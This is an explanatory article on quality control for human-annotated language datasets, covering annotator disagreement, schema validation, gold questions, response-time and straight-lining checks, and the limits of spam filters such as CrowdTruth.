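# Quality control for human-annotated language datasets

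## What annotation quality control looks for

Annotation means attaching labels to data. In language technology, people read texts and record a judgment about each one, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers train language models on many of these labels. Others become the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions on which researchers score and compare models. Annotators make mistakes, and quality control is the series of checks a project uses to find and correct them, both before it releases the dataset and sometimes long afterwards. These checks are not easy to design, because a difference between two people's labels is often not a mistake.

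In one scene from *CEI* (2026), a benchmark by Chun, Sussman and colleagues, two siblings usually share the cooking and chores, but one has lately been cancelling and leaving the evenings to the other. Tonight, right before dinner, that sibling is leaving to see friends, and the other replies, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." Three students each picked the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight, and they picked three different ones. The students came closer to agreeing on another scene, in which a colleague asks why Jamie's slides skipped some key data and Jamie offers everyone donuts.

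| Item | First annotation | Second annotation | Third annotation | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling leaves before dinner | sadness | surprise | joy | sadness |
| Jamie offers donuts | surprise | surprise | anger | surprise |

Each scene is an item, a single unit to label. The students are annotators, a term that also covers paid crowd workers and domain experts. An annotation is one annotator's label for one item, and the gold label is the label that the dataset publishes as correct. A majority vote decided the gold label for the donut scene. Combining several annotations in this way is called aggregation. The dinner scene had no majority, so a reviewer read the annotations and chose sadness, because the scene describes growing resentment. This kind of decision by a reviewer is called adjudication. A project can also keep the whole distribution as a soft label instead of choosing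 one answer. For the dinner scene, the soft label would be one third for each emotion.

Chun and colleagues suggest that one could hear sarcastic joy in the reply, so the annotator who chose joy may not have been wrong. But a careless click would have left the same record.

### What a wrong gold label costs

A model trains on many examples, so the correct labels help counteract a few scattered wrong ones. Wrong labels can still do harm, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even modest rates of them reduced accuracy. When annotators make the same mistake consistently, the model learns it as a rule. But training can tolerate a good deal of error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites proposals for using errors and disagreement in training, which may even produce models that outperform those trained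 on cleaner labels.

Errors in a benchmark's gold labels directly distort its scores. The scoring program compares each answer with the gold label, so when the label is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong and an answer that repeats the error gets credit. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores 95%. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) reports a mathematical case in which one reference value, taken from a paper, was wrong. Twelve models that had found the right value scored 49.82%, and the two that had reproduced the error scored 100%.

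When the best systems score less than a point apart, a few percent of wrong gold labels can decide their order. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns of this for the task of picking the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. The effect can also be much larger. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck questions that a model had failed. After the physicists corrected the grading and removed faulty questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers 202 questions and the second 116. The physicists also looked only at failures, so they would have missed answer-key errors that favoured the model. Even so, much of the model's apparent weakness in physics came from errors in the benchmark. Gold labels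 are frozen at release, as Land notes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), and later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes.

### Why annotators give different labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) define an annotation error as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason. When people give the same item different labels for valid reasons, they treat this as legitimate disagreement, which researchers usually call human label variation. Four sources of differing labels matter in practice, and they do not divide neatly into errors and legitimate disagreement.

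The simplest problem is a slip, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading a text after hours of work. In an example from Chew and colleagues, the same person marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed tended to blame tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text by its keywords, more than deliberate cheating. All of these cause annotation errors, and the remedies are to give the annotator feedback, retrain them or, as a last resort, replace them.

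An annotator who misreads clear guidelines, the written instructions on which label to use when, makes an annotation error. Guidelines can also fail to cover a case. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where Berlin could be a location or, as shorthand for a government, an organisation. Without a rule for this case, annotators have to guess. Their guesses are not errors, but they leave the dataset inconsistent. The project then has to write the missing rule and relabel the affected items, because retraining annotators on the old guidelines would not help.

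Sometimes the text doesn't determine a single correct label. Whether a post with a slur is hateful can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets, and the post alone may not reveal that. Both labels are then legitimate, and the project can add context, drop the item or keep both answers. According to *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), even an expert would be unsure how to label an ambiguous item. If an expert would know the answer but a novice gets it wrong, the item is merely difficult and the novice's label is an annotation error. The paper also treats ambiguity as a product of the text and the guideline together, so a better rule sometimes removes it.

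The last source is a real difference of judgment. People who understand both the text and the task still differ over what is offensive, funny or helpful. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who see the remark "You're being ridiculous". One always calls it offensive and the other never does, so both are consistent, unlike the person with Venus. Whether their difference counts as an error depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive projects from prescriptive ones. A descriptive project is meant to record what different people believe, so the disagreement is part of the data. A prescriptive project requires everyone to apply one stated policy, such as a social media company's rules on hate speech, so an annotator who follows personal opinion against that policy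 has made an error.

The share of disagreement from each of the four sources varies with the task. For one set of offensive-language tweets, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) attributes under 1% of the disagreement to sloppiness and over 65% to subjective judgment, but a task with factual answers would surely have a different split. Other lists of sources are also in use. Harvey and colleagues add the annotator's identity as a separate source. If a project asks what people prefer and a crowd worker passes the question to a chatbot, the answer is useless even if it sounds sensible.

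### Reliability and validity

Annotation is reliable if repeating it would produce the same labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) includes stability, reproducibility and accuracy in following the guidelines under reliability. A process is stable if it does not drift as annotators grow tired or learn on the job, and reproducible if different annotators working from the same documents produce the same results.

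Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether the labels capture what the project set out to measure. Suppose a guideline told annotators to judge mood by counting cheerful words. Everyone would mark "Well, that went great," said after a disaster, as happy. The annotators would agree perfectly, but their labels would be worthless for studying sarcasm. Klie and colleagues write that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Reliability is also much easier to measure, because annotators' labels can be compared with one another but not directly with what they are meant to capture.

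Because of that imbalance, teams are tempted to improve the number they have. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, annotators could not tell whether to count one exchange once or three times. The team enlarged the unit from a sentence to a longer passage, which it expected to raise agreement. But a claim about a woman's sexual wishes that was repeated three times in the passage now counted only once, even though repetition affects how strongly such a claim influences a listener. The team gave up some validity for reliability. That may have been the right choice, but no one could tell from the agreement figure that the team had made it.

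Low agreement is just as hard to interpret on its own, because it can come from careless annotators or from careful annotators working on an open question.

### From pilot to final audit

Quality control starts before the main annotation. In a pilot, a small team labels a small batch, ideally one with many awkward cases, compares the results and rewrites the guidelines where they were unclear. Klie and colleagues advise a further trial with the people who will do the main job, because experts who test their own guidelines fill the gaps with unwritten knowledge. Annotators then learn the guidelines in training. A meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, cited by Klie and colleagues, found higher agreement with more intensive training. Experts benefit from training too, since they may know the field but not the project.

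Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree more often. Röttger and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who marked each post as hateful or not. Average agreement was 94% in the group with detailed guidelines, 73% in the group with only a short definition of hate speech, and 74% in the group that answered from personal feeling, so the short definition did not increase agreement. The detailed guidelines led annotators to apply one view of hate speech consistently, but the experiment could not show whether that view was a good one. Few projects mention preventive measures such as pilots and annotator training. Klie and colleagues found a pilot in 22% of the papers they read on human-annotated datasets, and Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found training reported for under a fifth of annotation tasks.

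Once annotations arrive, quick automatic checks usually come first. A schema check tests whether each record has the required fields, permitted values and consistent references. A record for the dinner scene would fail if it had no emotion, or if it had "annoyed", which is not among the eight. The project then uses statistics to find annotators who answer implausibly fast, give nearly every item the same label, or miss gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the work. An odd result leads to a flag, which sends an annotation, item or annotator for further review but does not establish that anything is wrong.

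Measuring agreement makes more sense after this step because one person who clicks at random lowers the figure for everybody. Agreement coefficients such as kappa and alpha express how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Items on which annotators disagree are also flagged. Labels have to be aggregated after that, since a combined label no longer shows who disagreed. Experts review the flagged items and decide the correct labels. Finally, someone audits the finished dataset by drawing a random sample, including items that no check flagged, and counting the wrong labels. If 12 of 300 are wrong, the estimated residual error rate, the share of labels still wrong after all the checks, is 4%.

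In practice, annotation projects return to earlier steps. Klie and colleagues recommend annotating in batches, evaluating each one and correcting the labels, guidelines or annotator training before starting the next. *DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial data analysis, follows this pattern, with a pilot, a consistency check and a guideline revision before formal annotation, as well as several levels of verification. Changing a rule partway through can make earlier batches out of date, and they then have to be relabeled.

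### Missed errors and lost disagreement

Quality control can fail by leaving errors in a dataset or by removing legitimate disagreement, and a single rule can do both. Suppose a project collects three annotations for each of 1,000 items and deletes every item without a unanimous vote. The majority label is wrong on 60 items, and annotators differ for good reasons on another 200. Of the 60 errors, 50 have a split vote, while on the other 10 all three annotators made the same mistake. The rule deletes 250 items, 200 of which had nothing wrong with them, and keeps the 10 unanimous errors. The error rate falls from 6% to 1.3%, but the dataset now contains only items that people find clear, so a benchmark made from it cannot test a model on unclear ones.

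Gentler methods have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A majority vote keeps the donut scene but discards the judgment of the one annotator who saw anger in it. Klie and colleagues repeat a warning that voting can suppress valid minority views, and they prefer improving the guidelines to cover edge cases over filtering those cases out. Annotators can suffer too. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale was more likely caused by an unclear task or by texts without enough information.

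The final audit catches only the first kind of failure, because its sample doesn't include deleted items or outvoted labels. Klie and colleagues suggest publishing every individual annotation beside the gold labels, which is a partial safeguard. Chun and colleagues did this, and it is the only reason an outsider can see that two of the three annotators did not choose sadness for the sibling left to make dinner.

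## Automatic checks on each record

A schema check compares each record with the project's schema, which lists the required fields and permitted values. The check doesn't depend on what the text means. *Definitions* (Morente-Oria, 2025), a guide for European statisticians, describes such validation as testing whether a combination of values belongs to a set of acceptable combinations. The check usually runs in seconds, so a project can apply it to every record instead of a sample.

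### Seven faults in one record

Suppose annotators read short scenes, choose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight, and mark the phrase that shows it best. The project has 300 scenes, numbered from 1 to 300. One annotation looks like this:

```
{
  "id": "a-107",
  "item_id": "scene-940"
  "text": "I can make dinner again.",
  "emotion": "sad",
  "phrase": "again",
  "phrase_start": 17,
  "phrase_end": 22,
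  "opened": "14:05:10",
  "submitted": "14:03:52"
}
```

The rules below are ordered roughly from simplest to most demanding. Character positions start at zero, and the end position is one past the last character of the phrase.

| Rule | Fault |
|---|---|
| The structure is valid | There is no comma after "scene-940" |
| Required fields are present | The annotator's identifier is missing |
| Values are on the permitted list | The list has "sadness", not "sad" |
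| Identifiers are unique | Another annotation already has the identifier a-107 |
| Text spans match the source | Positions 17 to 22 hold a space and "agai"; "again" runs from 18 to 23 |
| References resolve | Scene 940 does not exist |
| Related fields are consistent | The annotator submitted the answer before opening the scene |

A program cannot read the record until someone adds the comma, so the other six faults stay hidden. Later checks can depend on earlier ones in the same way. In Universal Dependencies' *UD Tools*, for example, some tests are safe to run only after others have passed.

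*BigBIO* (2022), a project that converts biomedical text datasets to a common format, tests for most of these faults. Every passage, entity and relation has its own identifier, and each reference must point to an item of the right type. A relation between a drug and a disease, for example, must point to two entities, not another relation. For multiple-choice questions, the answer must be among the choices. The project also found several published datasets with misplaced text spans, some of them off by a single character. A person reading the labels could easily miss this because the phrase stored in the record looks right, but a model that learns from the positions would get the wrong characters.

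### The Universal Dependencies validator

Universal Dependencies is an international collection of treebanks, which are sets of sentences with their grammar marked as trees. Each sentence has one root word, and every other word points to the word it depends on, called its head. In "She reads books", "reads" is the root, and "She" and "books" point to it as its subject and object. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) lists 2,337,062 sentences. That is far too many to recheck by hand for every release, so the project runs a validator with five levels of tests, described in its *UD Validation since release 2.5*.

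| Level | What the validator tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File format | Each word's line has ten columns |
| 2 | Basic concepts | The part of speech is one of 17 tags, and the sentence forms a tree with a root |
| 3 | Guidelines for all languages | Certain relations, such as the one that joins "apples" to "pears" in "apples and pears", always run from left to right |
| 4 | Labels for one language | The language's documentation includes the label and permits it with this part of speech |
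| 5 | Guidelines for one language | Only listed words can be auxiliary verbs, like "have" in "have eaten" |

Checking that each value is permitted is not enough to enforce the tree rule at level 2. If "she" points to "reads" and "reads" points back to "she", both heads are real words in the sentence, but the result is a loop with no root. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without giving it worked examples. All 2,077 of the model's answers had the required format, but only 2,017 were proper trees. Five of the 60 failures had no root or more than one, so the rest broke other rules, such as the ban on loops. People can make these mistakes too. The project behind *AfriSUD* (2026), a set of treebanks for African languages, ran automatic checks for loops and for missing or extra roots, even though each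 team agreed on a final analysis of every sentence.

A new treebank must pass all the required tests before its first release. The project keeps adding tests at the higher levels, and a treebank that passed the earlier ones can stay in later releases even if the new tests find old errors in it. Its maintainers can fix these errors gradually, but they may not reintroduce a type of error they have removed. A released treebank may therefore fail the current tests, and *UD Tools* mentions treebanks with hundreds of thousands of errors and warnings.

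### Evidence links, duplicates and timing

In many newer datasets, a record holds a chain of evidence as well as a label. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 581 questions that AI assistants answer by searching a person's files. Each record has an answer, numbered pieces of evidence for it, and a series of reasoning steps that cite the evidence by number. Every number cited must match a piece of evidence in the record. Every file path must lead to an existing file, every page number must lie within its document, and every time range must fit within its recording. A question whose reasoning is labelled "basic" cannot also have the label "computation", "verification" or "summarization".

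HippoCamp's scripts also look for near-duplicate questions by measuring how similar they are. A repeated question counts twice in a benchmark score, and a copy in the training data lets a model answer from memory. Exact copies are easy to find, but a similarity threshold can wrongly match "What did I pay for the March flight?" with "What did I pay for the May flight?", which differ by one word but need different answers. It can also miss two questions that ask for the same fact in almost entirely different words. Yang and colleagues also merged questions that expressed the same need in different words, and removed repeats that required the same files and reasoning.

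*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of the times in each record. Its annotators worked on videos in which an instructor watches a user do a task, such as making coffee, and offers spoken help. When the instructor speaks without being asked, the annotation records three times: the first sign that help may be needed (ES), the moment the need is clear (EO), and the point after which help is no longer useful (LU). The checks require ES ≤ EO and ES < LU. In one video, the user reaches for a fork instead of a knife, and the three times are 81.20, 82.84 and 85.38 seconds. This record passes, but swapping the first two times would make it fail. When the instructor responds to something the user said, the checks require R < LU, where R is the moment the user finishes speaking. No rule requires EO to come before LU, perhaps because a user can start to correct a mistake before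 it is clear.

### Hard and soft rules

A hard rule forbids impossible values, while a soft rule flags unlikely ones. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) lists two checks on population figures that show the difference. Men plus women must equal the total, and women should make up half the total, give or take 10%. If the sum is wrong, at least one of the three figures is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Accurate figures can break the second rule in a country with many male migrant workers, such as Qatar.

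Suppose the emotion project also asks how pleasant the speaker feels, from −3 to 3, and an annotator chooses "joy" with a rating of −3. The annotator may have read the scale backwards. But someone who heard sarcastic joy in the sibling's reply about dinner might give the same answer, using the rating for the speaker's underlying feeling. A soft rule, like the contradiction check in CEI, flags the annotation for a person to review. A hard rule would delete every annotation with this reading, so the finished dataset would contain no examples of it for a model to learn from.

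Universal Dependencies uses warnings for rules with legitimate exceptions, and a treebank that triggers only warnings still counts as valid. *BigBIO* issues warnings because some of its source datasets already contained misplaced entity spans, and a strict test would have excluded those datasets.

Even a hard rule can be wrong or have an incomplete list of permitted values. A Finnish sentence may contain an English phrase with grammatical features that Finnish lacks, so the Universal Dependencies validator lets annotators mark the language of individual words and then applies that language's lists. According to Universal Dependencies' *Validation*, maintainers can add a label to a language's list only after they have documented it, so a rejected label may be sensible but not yet documented. When data fail a rule, Morente-Oria allows staff to correct the data or to accept them and update the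 rule.

A schema can also prevent annotators from recording a second valid answer. *BigBIO* allows one type per entity, so if a dataset classes "copper" (an example from its instructions) as both "Pharmacologic Substance" and "Biologically Active", contributors have to enter the word twice, with separate identifiers. If a form accepts only one emotion, an annotator who hears both sadness and joy has to drop one, and no later check can recover it.

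### Blocking bad input or rejecting it later

Many annotation tools can run checks while the annotator is still working. In Prodigy, a project can add a function that shows an alert and blocks an answer until it passes, according to the support thread *Cancelling prodigyanswer event*. INCEpTION normally stops annotators from marking a document as finished while a required field is empty, according to Richard (2025) on its mailing list. Early checks help because the annotator still has the text on screen and knows what the answer was meant to be. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, likewise advises finding errors as early as possible and having them corrected by people who know how the data arose.

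If a check blocks an annotator's honest answer because it is not on the list, the annotator will probably choose another one just to get past the alert, and the resulting record will look clean. For soft rules, the annotator needs a way to keep an unusual answer. In *Update history_text after annotation*, a Prodigy user, zkl, asked for warnings because the tool could only raise errors, while some answers just needed a second look. iMerit's *Label Validation* describes a tool, Ango Hub, that lets the project manager choose whether each check blocks an answer or lets the annotator submit it anyway. A warning that appears every time people pair joy with a low rating may still nudge them towards the usual answer, so it may be better to flag those annotations without alerting the annotator.

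Some checks can't run at entry because they need other people's records or the whole dataset. The project must then decide how to handle records that fail, and silently deleting them can bias the dataset. Suppose 200 of 1,000 social media posts contain emoji. The annotation tool counts an emoji as two characters, but the checking script counts it as one, so any phrase marked after an emoji appears misplaced. If the script drops the 100 posts where this happens, the share of posts with emoji falls from 20% to 11%. If people use emoji mostly when joking, the dataset also loses many of its jokes, even though every remaining record is valid.

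Something similar could have happened to *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025), a treebank of conversations with children that combines three earlier ones. Many sentences failed validation because the part-of-speech tags, which software had assigned in two of the sources, did not fit the grammatical relations. Phrasal verbs such as "pick up" caused some of these failures. Three trained graduate students corrected the failed sentences by hand. Deleting them would probably have removed many sentences with phrasal verbs.

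When records can't be repaired, a project can keep the rejected ones, note which rule each one broke, and compare rejection rates across labels, languages and annotators. *BigBIO* prints the number of records of each type so that contributors can compare it with the number in the original publication and notice missing data. *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026), which used a language model to annotate texts in an archaic form of Greek, warns that repeating a failed step even once without recording it can change later scores. Its pipeline tracks progress and puts failed batches in a queue.

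### Wrong labels that pass every check

Kielipankki's *Tool in Mylly*, the documentation for a Finnish validator of text collections, includes a deliberately broken file. The validator reports the missing and misplaced tags, but it cannot catch "nay" written for "any". Similarly, HippoCamp's scripts can confirm that page 3 of a document exists, but checking whether that page supports the answer is partly left to human reviewers.

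FLUID's reviewers changed many values that an ordering rule could not have flagged. Language models proposed the times for one of its two sets of videos, and people then reviewed all of those times. The reviewers moved 78.6% of the times at which the need for help became clear, by a median of 1.46 seconds. In the fork example, a time 1.46 seconds too late would be 84.30, which is still between the other two times and so passes the ordering rule.

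Checking a record's form also cannot distinguish an error from a legitimate alternative. *THIVLVC* (2026) compares a program's grammatical analyses of Latin with human ones. The human annotation of one sentence was probably wrong, while other differences came from valid choices about how to annotate. In either case, a validator can accept both analyses.

Similarly, if an annotator clicks the wrong emotion for the scene with the siblings, the record is still valid. Finding the mistake requires comparing the label with the annotator's other work, other people's labels for the scene, or the predictions of a model trained on similar data.

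## Finding careless or dishonest annotators

A wrong label in a valid record looks the same whether the annotator misread one text or never read any of them. The difference appears only across many annotations, so projects check annotators as well as records. Researchers often call someone who answers without doing the task a spammer, although they disagree about how much carelessness the word covers. Removing an annotator discards all of that person's labels, so a mistaken removal can lose hundreds of careful ones.

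### Questions with known answers

Gold questions look like ordinary items, and experts usually supply the correct answers. An attention check tells the annotator what to pick, for example "Please select 'Positive' for this item". An annotator who reads carefully but has misunderstood the guidelines will pass the attention checks but fail the gold questions, and probably needs more training.

Luck strongly affects annotators' scores when there are few gold questions. *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, gives sample settings that insert a gold question every 20 items and set a minimum accuracy of 70% after ten gold questions. If there are two possible labels, someone who clicks at random has about a 17% chance of passing. A careful annotator who can answer 80% of such questions correctly has about a 12% chance of failing. With 20 gold questions, these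 chances drop to 6% and 9%, but the annotator will have labelled about 400 items by then.

Attention checks are easier, so a project can be stricter, though even careful people miss one now and then. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had crowd workers label posts about well-being, with three checks in each bundle of 30 posts, and excluded a worker's annotations after two failures. An honest worker who overlooks one check in 20 would fail two out of three less than 1% of the time. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened the workers and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that long texts and subjective judgments do not suit crowd work. When so many workers fail, the task or the check may also be part of the problem.

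A gold question is fair only if it has one defensible answer. One of Potato's sample questions is the review "The food was okay but nothing special", with "neutral" as the correct label. Someone who thinks the reviewer was disappointed could reasonably choose "negative", and a project with many such questions would screen out people who read reviews that way.

Potato can also turn an ordinary item into a gold question once three annotators agree on it. This saves experts' time, but three people can make the same mistake, and the tool would then mark down anyone who got the item right. They can also agree by chance on a contested item. If 70% of people would give one label and 30% another, three random annotators will all choose the more common label about a third of the time. About 30% of later annotators will then fail the item for giving a legitimate answer.

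A cheater has to recognise these checks to evade them. Attention checks are easy to recognise, since a person can skim each text for an instruction. Gold questions are harder to spot, but annotators can learn and share the answers if a project keeps reusing a small set. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes the work of a researcher named Litman, who found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys. Litman also found people buying and selling worker accounts for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. An annotator whom a project has blocked could buy an account and start again.

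A project can also show the same item twice, some distance apart, and compare the two answers. This requires no known answer, so it works for subjective tasks too. Two people who disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive would both pass if each gave the same answer both times. Someone who clicks at random between two labels would match on all of six repeated items less than 2% of the time. The check misses anyone who always gives the same label. An honest annotator may also change their mind about an ambiguous text, so a mismatch on a clear item is stronger evidence of careless or dishonest work.

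### Response times

Response times can show that an annotator answered too quickly to have read the text. A project can set a fixed minimum time, such as the three seconds in one of Potato's examples, but a limit that suits a tweet is far too short for a news article. It often makes more sense to compare the response times of people who labelled the same items.

Suppose nine annotators label the same text and take 9, 48, 52, 55, 60, 61, 63, 70 and 75 seconds. The usual way to find an outlier is the z-score, the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. The mean is 54.8 seconds and the sample standard deviation is 19.1, so the fastest annotator's score is (9 − 54.8) / 19.1 = −2.4. A rule that flags scores beyond 2.5 in either direction would not flag this annotator.

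The ordinary z-score fails because the 9 lowers the mean and more than doubles the standard deviation, which would be 9.0 for the other eight times alone. No value in a group of nine can have an ordinary z-score beyond 2.67, so a cutoff of 3 would never flag anyone.

The modified z-score uses medians, which one extreme value hardly moves:

modified z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the times from their own median. The median time is 60 seconds, and the distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 51, so the MAD is 8. The fastest annotator's score is 0.6745 × (9 − 60) / 8 = −4.3, well past the cutoff. The next largest score in absolute value is 1.3, for the annotator who took 75 seconds. The constant 0.6745 puts the scores on the same scale as ordinary z-scores, because half of the values in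 a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean.

The score is undefined if more than half of the times are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This can happen with short items and times recorded in whole seconds. If five of the nine annotators rush, the median is a rushed time, and the careful annotators look slow. An annotator who takes a ten-minute break during an item gets a score of 45.5, so a check for carelessness should probably look only at fast times. Fast answers throughout a batch are stronger evidence of carelessness than a single fast answer, which may come from someone who found the item easy. An annotator who knows about the timer can evade the check by waiting before clicking.

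### Straight-lining

Straight-lining, or giving the same answer to nearly every item, requires no reading and passes any test of consistency. One way to measure it is the entropy of an annotator's labels, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the annotator's answers that each label received. The entropy is 0 for someone who always picks the same label and 1.58 for someone who uses three labels equally often.

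How much an annotator's answers should vary depends on the items. If 95% of posts are harmless, a random batch of 50 will contain only harmless posts about 8% of the time, and a careful annotator will then give 50 identical answers. To tell careful annotators from careless or dishonest ones, a project can compare people who labeled the same batch, or include in every batch a few posts with a gold label other than "harmless".

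*VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this check to ratings of 3,090 charts and dashboards. Three crowd workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as readability and colour, and the system flagged anyone who gave the same score on all six. Xie and colleagues consider this pattern unlikely in a genuine evaluation, but an average chart could honestly earn six 3s. Workers rated charts in batches of 15, and repeating the pattern on every chart in a batch would have been much stronger evidence than doing it once. A worker can also evade the flag by changing one score on each chart.

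### Distance from other annotators

VisJudge-Bench also has a rule for outlying scores. If two of the three scores are at most 2 points apart and the third is more than 1.5 points from both, the rule suggests dropping the third and averaging the other two. For scores of 4, 4 and 1, it suggests dropping the 1.

On a ten-point scale, three annotators might give 3, 5 and 7. The rule can drop the 7 and return 4, because the 3 and 5 are close enough and the 7 is far from both. But it can also drop the 3 and return 6, because the 5 and 7 are equally close. The mean and median of all three scores are both 5. The scores 1, 3 and 5 cause the same problem on VisJudge-Bench's own five-point scale, where the result is 2 or 4. Using 1.5 for both limits would remove the ambiguity, since at most one pair could then be close while the third score was far from both.

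In VisJudge-Bench, the rule only produces suggestions. Three experts reviewed every chart and could accept, change or reject the suggestion, and they used the one from this rule for about 4% of the charts. If a project applied the rule automatically, the choice between 4 and 6 would depend on the order in which the program makes its comparisons. Even when the rule has only one possible result, being outnumbered two to one is weak evidence that a score is wrong.

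Comparing annotators over many items gives better evidence, and Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, describe a widely used way to do it, called CrowdTruth. It has three measures for each worker:

- how closely the worker's labels match those of each other worker on the items they share
- how closely they match the combined labels of everyone else on each item
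- how many labels the worker ticks per item, since ticking many makes a match more likely.

The project marks a worker as a spammer if these measures fall outside one standard deviation for the task, and then checks a sample of the results by hand.

In one example, ten workers describe a sound with keywords. Five of them write "animal", three write "dog barking" and one writes "loud". If "loud" was that worker's only keyword, the worker gets no credit for this sound, even if the sound was loud, because nobody else chose that word. Dumitrache and colleagues respond that they want to find workers who disagree constantly, not to penalise disagreement with the majority, and that one unusual keyword makes little difference over hundreds of sounds. CrowdTruth also preserves minority labels from the workers it keeps. For this sound, "animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47, whereas a majority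 vote would discard "dog barking".

This protects people who dissent occasionally well. It gives less protection to someone with a consistently unusual view, such as an annotator with a lower threshold for what is offensive, who will constantly disagree for a legitimate reason. The cutoff is also relative to the group. If scores are normally distributed, about 16% of workers fall more than one standard deviation below the average on any one measure, even if none are spammers.

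Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, tested CrowdTruth on a large set of Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. They read the labels of 60 workers with very high or very low CrowdTruth scores and judged how many were correct. CrowdTruth's scores almost matched their own when they reduced the ratings to toxic and non-toxic, with a mean squared error of 0.01, but the error was 0.31 with the original five-point scale. Even with two labels, CrowdTruth found the spammers but could not separate workers who made occasional mistakes from workers with valid minority judgments. Balayn and Bozzon accepted this because only 2.33% of the workers were in doubt. Some dissent is normal, since only 10.5% of the workers left after the spammers were removed always agreed with the majority.

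### What spam filters remove

To find out whom such filters remove, researchers need a dataset whose spammers have already been identified by other means. Few such datasets exist, because projects usually delete spammers' answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found two they could use.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Known spammers |
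|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Rate 350 chatbot conversations for harm on a 3-point scale | 123 | 19 |
| Mechanical Turk survey | Answer 16 opinion questions about crowd work on a 7-point scale | 207 | 40 |

They ranked the annotators using CrowdTruth, each person's average kappa against everyone else, and MACE, a model that estimates annotators' accuracy while combining their labels. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators a few at a time. At each step they measured how many people the filter classified correctly and how much the remaining labels differed from those of the genuine annotators.

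A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES annotators correctly, because 104 of the 123 are genuine. Kappa and MACE beat that only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and CrowdTruth quickly did worse. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat removing nobody. The best results came from removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. In DICES that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would stay in the dataset.

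Removing more annotators made the labels less varied, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety fastest. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average label on each item also moved away from the average among genuine annotators. The filters were increasingly removing honest people with unusual opinions.

Most of the known spammers had label patterns much like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave unusually uniform labels, with very low entropy, but filters based on agreement work best against people who answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with artificial spammers. All three methods found the ones who clicked at random, but only MACE worked against those who always gave the most common answer, and only on DICES.

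This kind of spammer can score as well on agreement as an honest annotator. Suppose 70 of 100 posts are clearly harmless and honest annotators split evenly on the other 30. Two honest annotators will agree on about 85 posts: all 70 clear ones and about half of the rest. Someone who marks every post as harmless without reading it will also agree with each of them on about 85. Constant answers should earn no credit under kappa, but in the simulation kappa did no better than CrowdTruth.

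The datasets' creators identified spammers by combining attention checks, timing and manual review. Some of the people they listed may have been honest, which would help explain why they resembled good annotators. The evidence also comes from only two datasets, both of which ask for opinions. On tasks with factual answers, disagreement is a better sign of carelessness, so filters should work better. For subjective tasks, the results support removing only the few most extreme annotators based on their labels, and using gold questions and response times to find the remaining spammers.

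### Annotators who use language models

All of these checks are designed to catch annotators who give poor answers because they make little effort. An annotator who uses a chatbot can make little effort and still give plausible answers. Estimates of how often annotators do this vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things.

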